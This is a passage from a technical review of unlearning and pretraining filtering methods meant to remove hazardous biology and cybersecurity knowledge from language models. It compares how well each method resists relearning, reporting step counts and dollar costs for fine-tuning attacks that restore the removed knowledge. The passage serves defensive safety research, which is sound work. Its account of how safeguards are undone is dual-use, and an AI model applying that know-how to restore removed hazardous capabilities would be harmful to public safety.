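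If relearning works by repairing damage to shared directions, forgetting that doesn't damage them should last. Sondej and Yang tested this in 50 unlearning runs. In each run, they recorded WMDP accuracy when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then retrained the model. After retraining, accuracy was no higher than it had been at the 0.1% mark. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this pattern held, so it may not apply to other models or data.

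### The recovery formula

Xiao and colleagues measured recovery separately for each direction. They computed the principal components of the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP layers on the forget set. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the output for a given word in the original, unlearned and relearned models. The recovery ratio along component $v_k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\;v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\;v_k\rangle}.$$

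If unlearning moves the output along $v_k$ from 5 to 1, and relearning moves it back to 4.6, relearning has reversed 90% of the change and the ratio is 0.9. Gradient ascent changed the output mostly along the dominant components, where relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along the minor components. NPO, RMU and training with low-rank adapters produced the same pattern.

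Their theory predicts that

$$R_k \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. Each step closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, and that share is larger where the variance is larger. Take $cT=3$. A direction with variance 1 has then recovered 95% of its original position, while a direction with variance 0.01 has recovered 3%. The weaker direction needs 100 times as many steps to reach the same point.

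The formula assumes that the model's activations change in proportion to changes in its weights, at rates that stay fixed throughout training. OGD's guarantee relies on the same neural tangent kernel idealisation. Xiao and colleagues consider it a useful approximation when training is short, but their relearning tests on WMDP went through the data 100 times, which makes the approximation less reliable. The formula is therefore more credible for explaining which directions recover first than for predicting how much knowledge will return. It also assumes that the relearning texts use the same dominant directions as the forget set.

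Xiao and colleagues give a separate argument that some of the forgotten knowledge may not return however long relearning continues, although the formula, taken literally, implies that all of it would. Activations along minor components vary in ways specific to each text. When training averages the gradients over many examples, the contributions along a minor component largely cancel, so extra steps have little effect. This argument depends on the relearning data leaving out the forgotten facts. Someone who already has those facts can teach them to the model again, but has less need of the model.

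### Where each method intervenes

CIR filters a layer's inputs $x$ and output gradients $\delta$ before multiplying them into the outer products $\delta x^\top$ that make up the weight gradient. For each MLP layer it trains, it computes the mean and principal components of the inputs and of the output gradients on the forget set. It then projects out the mean and the leading components, 24 for the inputs and 36 for the gradients. Performance was about the same for any number between 12 and 48. Because the directions drift as the model changes, CIR recomputes them after each pass through the data.

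Sondej and Yang combined CIR with a loss they call MLP Breaking. This loss pushes an MLP layer's output on forget-set text towards a right angle with its original output, and falls to zero once the two are at right angles. Sondej and Yang had first tried losses based on the model's predicted words, the best of which stopped the model from recalling a hazardous answer, but the model could still recognise the answer among several options.

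RepSelect weakens the dominant directions instead of removing them, and it acts later in the process. It first trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to make the unwanted knowledge or behaviour clearer in the model. With the adapter in place, RepSelect sums the weight gradients over the whole forget set. It then uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's total gradient into directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and damps the strongest 512. It changes the weights once and discards the adapter.

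The damping divides the gradient's component along direction $i$ by $\sigma_i/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the weakest of the 512 strengths. RepSelect does this for the input side and again for the output side, so a component of strength $\sigma_i$ ends up with strength

$$\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2}{\sigma_i}.$$

Directions with strengths of 10, 5 and 1 end up with strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 1. RepSelect therefore changes the strongest direction least, whereas gradient ascent would change it most. Without damping, the same procedure failed to unlearn within the limit that Sondej and colleagues set on damage to other text.

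Damping one side alone would turn the strengths 10, 5 and 1 into 1, 1 and 1. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses updates that approximately equalise the strengths in this way, and reports that less knowledge returns after relearning. It justifies the update by the way transformers normalise the inputs to each layer, not by any claim about shared directions. Its main tests use TOFU's invented authors, so this result supports the hypothesis only indirectly.

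MCU changes the loss, before training computes any gradient. Let $P$ remove the mean direction and the top $K-1$ principal components of the forget-set activations. In RMU, the forgetting term for an activation $h$ becomes

$$\|Ph-cu\|^2,$$

where $u$ is RMU's random direction and $c$ sets its length. In MLP Breaking, $P$ applies to both the current and the original output. The loss no longer depends on the activation's position along the removed directions, so it exerts no direct pressure to change it. The weight updates themselves remain unrestricted, and they can still move activations along those directions. Developers can therefore use MCU and CIR together.

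### Whether the dominant directions are shared

Sondej and colleagues examined the directions that the biology forget set uses in several models. When they translated the dominant directions into words, they got general terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and common words such as "the" and "in". The weaker directions gave no readable words, but they responded most strongly to sentences about particular viral strains or laboratory systems. However, several of the sentences that most strongly activated the dominant directions also stated particular facts about anthrax, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appears.

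They then measured how much of the variance in forget-set and retained text lies along each group of directions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The retained text was general biology from the web. The table orders the directions by forget-set variance.

| Rank of direction | Share of forget-set variance | Share of retained variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
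| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 300–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |

The ratio should be higher for directions more specific to the forget set, and it is highest for the dominant directions. Sondej and colleagues nevertheless read its fall as evidence that the dominant directions are shared and the weak ones specific to the forget set. Their measurements in three other models also contradict that reading. There, the dominant directions were at least 20 times more closely aligned than the weak ones with the difference between average forget-set and average retained activations, so they are among the best directions for telling the two kinds of text apart.

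The top directions are shared in a weaker sense. Each of the top ten carries about 0.45% of the retained variance, compared with 0.036% for each direction in the last group, so retained text also varies more along the top directions than along any others. A direction for "virus" would fit both findings, because the word is common in ordinary biology text and much more common in the forget set. The paper's main text overstates the sharing when it attributes 36.4% of the retained variance to the top 50 directions. According to the table, the top 100 carry only about 14%. The 36.4% seems to be a share of the variance within the 400 directions analysed, which together carry about 28% of the retained total.

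The weaker sense is enough to justify damping the dominant directions. Suppose two directions would reduce hazardous knowledge equally well per unit of change, but retained text has a variance of 4 along the first and 1 along the second. For a fixed amount of disturbance to retained text, the best update moves four times as far along the second. Sondej and colleagues derive the general rule that the best update divides the gradient along each direction by the retained variance there, regardless of how specific the direction is to the forget set.

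They now recommend a version of RepSelect that follows the rule. It takes the directions from the retain set and divides by the squares of their strengths. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B on facts about real people, the probability of the forgotten answers after relearning was 23.8% with this version and 37.5% when the directions came from the forget set. On WMDP, the two versions were within 0.8 percentage points of each other. The recommended version is also closer to GPM.

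### Where the updates go

Ordinary unlearning concentrates its updates in the dominant directions. In the layer described in the table, the top 50 directions accounted for 33% to 41% of the measured update for the baseline methods, 34% for a simulated relearning attack, and about 6% for RepSelect. In Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 50% to 62% for the baselines and the attack, and about 4% for RepSelect.

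These are shares of the update within the analysed directions, not of the whole update. If the analysis covered 400 directions, an even spread would put 12.5% in the top 50, about twice RepSelect's share. A low share is expected from a method that damps these directions, so it doesn't by itself show that damping makes unlearning last.

Sondej and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment that confined the unlearning update to one band of directions at a time. Lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting, and relearning reversed less of it. For harmful answers about animal abuse, high-variance bands at first produced more forgetting in Qwen3.5-9B, but relearning then reversed more of it.

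They also prove a bound for a single layer. Suppose the unlearning update stays entirely out of the top $k$ directions, and the relearning update is a multiple of the forget-set gradient. The share of the relearning update that falls in the directions unlearning changed is

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the top $k$ directions carry 90% of the gradient's squared length, only 10% of the relearning update can fall along the directions that unlearning changed. This limits how far relearning can reverse the change to the weights, but the model could still regain the answer through changes along other directions.

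### How much returns after relearning

Sondej and Yang unlearned WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR as soon as the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Circuit breaking and gradient ascent with a retain term could barely lower WMDP accuracy within that limit, so they allowed these methods a rise of 3%. Even so, after relearning, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times that of the better baseline on biology questions and 30 times on cyber questions.

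An earlier abstract of the paper gave these figures as 30 and 6. Such ratios are unstable because the baselines barely lowered accuracy. If CIR lowers accuracy by 30 points, the ratio is 60 when the baseline lowers it by half a point, but 30 when the baseline lowers it by one point. CIR also relied partly on training with retained text. Without that training, accuracy after relearning was 51% on biology questions and 41% on cyber questions.

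Xiao and colleagues independently tested CIR with the same kind of data and the same model. They again retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. The table shows their results on WMDP's cyber questions, in per cent. Accuracy is the average probability the model gave the correct option.

| Method | MMLU | Cyber, after unlearning | Cyber, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
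| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 |

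CIR made the largest difference, but only in combination with MLP Breaking. With RMU, it prevented nearly all the damage to MMLU performance but lowered accuracy after relearning by just four points.

MCU without CIR lowered accuracy after relearning only slightly, by less than a point with RMU and by about four points with MLP Breaking. This is probably because MCU changes which outputs the loss penalises but doesn't filter the inputs $x$ in the outer products $\delta x^\top$. The weight updates can therefore still act mostly on the dominant input directions, which CIR removes.

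When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR, accuracy after relearning fell from 37.2% to 31.6%. The two versions had lost different amounts of knowledge before relearning, so the researchers also compared saved versions with nearly equal accuracy at that point. Accuracy after relearning was still lower with MCU, at 32.6% compared with 38.9% without it. On biology questions, the figures were 25.4% and 29.6%.

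Xiao and colleagues tested whether it matters which directions MCU removes. They removed either the 32 dominant directions, the next 32 in order of variance, or 32 random ones. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6%, 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively. Removing either of the other two sets was no better than using CIR alone. On biology, with eight directions, the order was the same but the differences were smaller (26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%). This is good evidence that the dominant directions matter, because the three versions differ only in which directions they remove.

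Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model so that small later changes to its weights have less effect. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it reached 28.5% on the cyber questions, a lower score than MCU's. This result is in an appendix but not in the paper's main table. SAM was less consistent on other data. On biology it gave 31.4%, compared with 26.4% for MCU and 29.7% for CIR alone.

The samples are small. A fifth of the 203 cyber questions is about 41, so MCU's 5.6-point improvement amounts to two or three questions. The improvement is more convincing because it also appeared in other models: MCU lowered cyber accuracy after relearning from 30.3% to 24.3% on Gemma2-9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% on Qwen3-8B. The choice of $K$ made little difference on the cyber questions, but on biology $K=2$ gave 36.7%, which is worse than CIR alone.

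### RepSelect's wider tests

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (15.7 billion weights), using five datasets. Three of them, WMDP biology, WMDP cyber and a set about real people, test knowledge. Of the other two, one tests for harmful answers about animal abuse and the other for a tendency to flatter the user.

Every method had the same limit on disruption. Unlearning stopped once the KL divergence between the model's word predictions on Wikipedia passages and the original model's exceeded 0.01. The main measure was the average probability the model gave, after relearning, to each word of the correct or harmful answer. The baselines were NPO, SimNPO, RMU, UNDIAL and gradient ascent with a retain term.

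RepSelect lowered this probability more than the best baseline in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. The drop was 4 to 40 times as large, with a median of 10. MMLU accuracy changed by half a point or less after unlearning WMDP biology or animal abuse. The reported scores average the best ten of 30 settings for each method, chosen by the same measure, which makes every method look better than it typically is. RepSelect still led when Sondej and colleagues compared the median settings instead.

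For Llama-3.1-8B on biology, most of RepSelect's lead reflects how much forgetting a method can achieve within a strict budget, and a smaller part reflects resistance to relearning. Before relearning, the answer probability was 16.0% in the original model, 13.7% after NPO and 2.0% after RepSelect. After relearning, the figures were 16.8%, 14.8% and 3.8%. NPO had lowered the probability only slightly, so there was little for relearning to restore.

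When Sondej and colleagues loosened the budget from 0.003 to 0.3, the baselines' answer probability after relearning stayed above 11%, while RepSelect's fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. At the loosest budget, though, RepSelect also lowered the MMLU score to 49%, from about 71% in the original model.

A model can assign a lower probability to an answer and still give that answer in other words. Sondej and colleagues therefore also had the retrained model write its own answers to the biology questions, and measured what share of the reference answer's words appeared. The share was 28.3% for the original model, 25.2% for NPO and 16.9% for RepSelect. RepSelect still did better, with a drop about 3.7 times as large as NPO's.

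In a separate test, the researchers left the weights unchanged and placed five example questions with answers before each WMDP biology question. NPO's score on Llama rose from 0.14 to 0.51, almost the original model's 0.52, while RepSelect's stayed at about 0.001. The paper describes this score as accuracy in one place and as answer probability in another. If it is accuracy on questions with four options, a model that had only lost the facts should score about 0.25 by guessing. A score near zero would then mean that RepSelect had also changed how the model answers such questions.

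### Rare facts and broad skills

These methods suit a developer who wants to remove particular facts and keep ordinary virology, because they largely spare the directions for "virus" and "RNA", on which both legitimate and harmful work depend. But a broad capability may also depend on those directions, so a model could probably lose the facts in the held-out questions and keep much of the capability those questions are meant to represent. None of the three papers tests this directly.

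The test data give some reason to think so. All three papers use a filtered version of WMDP that leaves out questions requiring skills. Sondej and Yang also dropped questions whose answers were 60 characters or longer, and made a forget set of three short sentences about each remaining fact. As in Deeb and Roger's test, the methods had also unlearned the facts held out from retraining. The results show that many facts in the forget set stay lost when someone retrains the model on others, but not that a model loses hazardous knowledge outside that set or the ability to combine facts into a plan.

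Sondej and Yang also warn that removing the common directions from the update could protect tendencies that developers want to remove, such as deceptiveness. Facts are rare in training text, so their representations are unlikely to be among the most common ones. A tendency, however, may appear in many texts.

RepSelect's results are consistent with this warning. It lowered Llama's answer probability after relearning by 77% on biology, from 16.8% to 3.8%, but by only about 13% on animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues note that the reductions for each word multiply, so a 50-word answer would keep only about 0.1% of its original probability. But that calculation applies to one exact answer, and the model could express the same harmful content in many other ways. Finding software flaws may resemble a tendency in this respect, since it draws more on general programming knowledge than on rare facts.

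Evidence about neighbouring knowledge is also limited. The disruption budgets use Wikipedia text, which contains little virology or security research. Sondej and colleagues had the unlearned Llama model continue 57 ordinary biology passages, and the overlap with the real continuations fell only from 31.3% to 30.8%. Continuing these passages is a much easier test than answering the safe, expert-level questions on which RMU and OrthoGrad did badly.

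CIR and RepSelect change only MLP layers, and Sondej and colleagues leave open whether the approach would also work in attention layers. Xiao and colleagues tested MCU only against attacks that retrain the model, and note that other prompts or reducing the weights' precision might still recover knowledge. Attacks adapted to RepSelect and MCU recovered little knowledge, but each method's designers ran these tests themselves, and independent groups might find weaknesses they missed.

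Scale may be the hardest problem in practice. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts than WMDP contains. CIR needs less than three seconds of computing time per fact, so computing time is not the main obstacle. Experts would also have to write better forget sets, which again means collecting dangerous facts in one place.

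## Separating hazardous knowledge during pretraining

Projection is limited by any overlap between hazardous and benign knowledge that remains in the model after pretraining. A developer who controls pretraining can steer hazardous knowledge into weights that are easy to delete later, or keep hazardous text out of the training data.

### Reserving weights for one subject

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary overlap across their six models. With this method, the developer reserves a few weights in every layer for one subject before training starts. The main test used biology as the subject and a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The reserved weights belonged to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer.

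Training then handles text in three ways:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights. The model computes every gradient as usual, but the method sets the gradients of all other weights to zero before the update.
- A random 10% of the other text changes only the unreserved weights. The method switches the reserved weights off while the model reads this text, so the model learns to manage without them.
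- The remaining 90% changes every weight, as in ordinary training.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

Mislabelled biology usually ends up in the text used to update every weight. For example, an article about a town may describe a local epidemic. But once the reserved weights have specialised in biology, they contribute much of the model's prediction of such a passage. Much of the update therefore changes those weights and is lost when the developer deletes them, an effect researchers call absorption.

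To measure how much knowledge from unlabelled text remains after removal, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its knowledge of Spanish. They had left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words), unlabelled. After removal, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage was lower for larger models, although the largest tested was still tiny. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Hazardous virology is much harder to tell from the rest of virology than Spanish is from English, and absorption probably works less well when the model can't easily tell two kinds of text apart.

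On Wikipedia, they compared gradient masking with two filters. One removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 95% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
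|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filter out biology and neighbouring sciences | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the models spent the time they saved on more general text.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that gradient masking gives the best trade-off, because it produces a higher biology loss at any given loss on other subjects. But a developer who mainly wants to keep the neighbouring sciences might prefer the plain biology filter, which did far less damage to medicine and chemistry. The filter left the model with the equivalent of 5% of the normal biology training instead of 1%. Whether the difference matters for safety is unclear, since these models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

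The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. An ordinary model treated with RMU took 50 steps. The model trained with the biology filter took 325, and those trained with the stricter filter or gradient masking took 350. Those 350 steps contained about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two-thirds as many as all of pretraining, so these models seem to have relearned most of the subject from scratch. Gradient masking may only have suppressed some of the knowledge, though, because when the researchers compared models with equal general knowledge, biology loss at first fell faster after gradient masking than after the biology filter.

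Gradient masking also lets a developer keep the complete model for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and release the reduced one to everyone else. But in the main test, the complete model had learned biology poorly, with a compute penalty of 85% before deletion. A looser separation lowered the penalty to 30% before deletion and from 99% to 88% after it.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended this idea by giving each subject its own removable module. It tested models of up to five billion weights on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. When all the training text was labelled, deleting a module had about the same effect as leaving that subject out of the training data. When half the text was unlabelled, the model still performed as well on the deleted subjects as an ordinary model does after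 60% of its training. With filtering of the training data instead, the figure was 85%.

### Leaving hazardous text out

Filtering is simpler to explain, and researchers have tested it on larger models. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used a language model to extract key terms from WMDP's biology forget set. The filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

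The researchers tried two versions of the filter on the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised text. The strict version again removed every document the keywords flagged, which was 9.4% of all documents. The milder version used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that it classified as harmless, so it removed only 5.0%. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

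The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from WMDP's biology forget set, over ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards that developers add after training withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge.

Filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. This is good evidence that they lacked the facts but could still understand text about the subject. It also means that a filtered model with a search tool can look up what it never learned. Circuit breaking prevented models from using such passages to answer, but no defense that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

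They found no loss of general ability or of high-school and college biology knowledge. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both scores because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much legitimate virology knowledge the model lost to the filter, which reacts to words such as "pathogen" and probably removed a good deal of virology text. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents only if more than half of what it flags is harmless.

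Anthropic reported a more modest effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance.

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents removes less harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine from models while keeping biology. Their classifier marks medical words and phrases. The model is not trained to predict these, and in one version they are also hidden from it. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than removing documents did. In models with 1.8 billion weights, hiding medical tokens left the model as good at medical text as an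 ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the computation, compared with about a 30th for document filtering.

Document filtering was also much less durable here than in the other studies. Recovering the medical knowledge took only 1.5 times as much retraining text for the filtered model as for one treated with RMU, compared with 13 times as much for the model trained with hidden tokens. Medical facts appear in many kinds of documents, so a document filter probably misses many of them.

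### Protein models and the price of recovery

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other organisations tested filtering on protein language models (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences, and biologists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

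Filtering selectively reduced performance on viral proteins. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on average across 31 viral datasets, and left it almost unchanged across 186 non-viral ones. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any model size. The effect on viral proteins grew with scale. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on these proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, while on non-viral proteins it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

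A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broader one. In the model with 650 million weights, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, compared with 0.161 for removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8%). The loss on virus families that stayed in the data was largely unaffected.

However, retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered model predicted best, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's increase in loss. Mutation predictions barely changed for the family that includes influenza. Filtering can't remove much ability where the unfiltered model has little. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be chance.

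Fine-tuning on the removed proteins cheaply restored the lost performance at every model size. The largest model was the most expensive to restore, taking 12 to 20 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and costing $47 to $79. Restoring it took about three to six times as much computation as restoring the 650-million-weight model, so Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

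The cost here is close to that of the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, although this result looks far worse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of those fine-tuning runs cost about $50, and they treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

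They expect the text to be harder to obtain than computing time. WMDP was expensive to produce, and collecting truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Most protein sequences, by contrast, are public. A filter may therefore stay effective longer when the removed data are scarce.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to come closer to removing knowledge instead of only suppressing it.

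Researchers first tested whether training a model to behave as if it had never learned something also removes the underlying knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs closely matched the oracle's on both languages. With a little retraining, it relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. The two models trained to match the oracle had behaved alike before retraining, so the difference must lie in what the bilingual model's weights still held.

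No developer has such an oracle for hazardous knowledge, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. They applied one of three unlearning methods, including RMU and gradient ascent with a retain term, and distilled the result into a randomly initialised student. The student resisted relearning much better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. It also inherited the teacher's faults. In one test, models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. RMU damaged addition and subtraction, and distillation then worked less well. A student distilled from a teacher that had lost ordinary virology would presumably lack it too.

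Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta$ are the unlearned model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, every weight shrinks to three-quarters of its value. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning harder but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computation.

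Those results come from small models and cleanly separated skills. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, with mild damage ($\alpha = 0.25$). Distillation slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods balanced durability and general skill about as well. The researchers blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

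### Timing, cost and labels

| Approach | When a developer can use it | Main cost | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | After training | A short round of fine-tuning or a single edit | A forget set and data that represent the skills to keep |
| Filtering | Before training | Under 1% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | A decision about every document or token |
| Selective gradient masking | During training | About 5% of training computation | Labels for the hazardous subject, with some tolerance for gaps |
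| Distillation | After unlearning | 60–80% of retraining in small tests | A forget set and a retain set for the teacher |

Filtering and gradient masking are cheap only for a developer who was already going to train a model. If someone discovers a new hazard after training, or decides that the filter was too broad, the developer has to repeat the full training run. Developers can apply projection within hours, and it works on any model whose weights are available. Distillation also works on an existing model, but it needs a lot of compute and general text. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the hazardous knowledge before distilling would add little to their costs.

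Distillation needs the fewest labels of the pretraining-scale methods. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the pretraining data in the small tests, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. Automated classifiers make that practical, but they reproduce someone else's definition of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from WMDP and say they didn't try to settle which biology knowledge is acceptable.

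Absorption helps with hazardous text that a classifier missed, but not with dual-use text, for which neither label is right. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when the abilities to remove overlap heavily with the ones to keep, separating them cleanly may be impossible.
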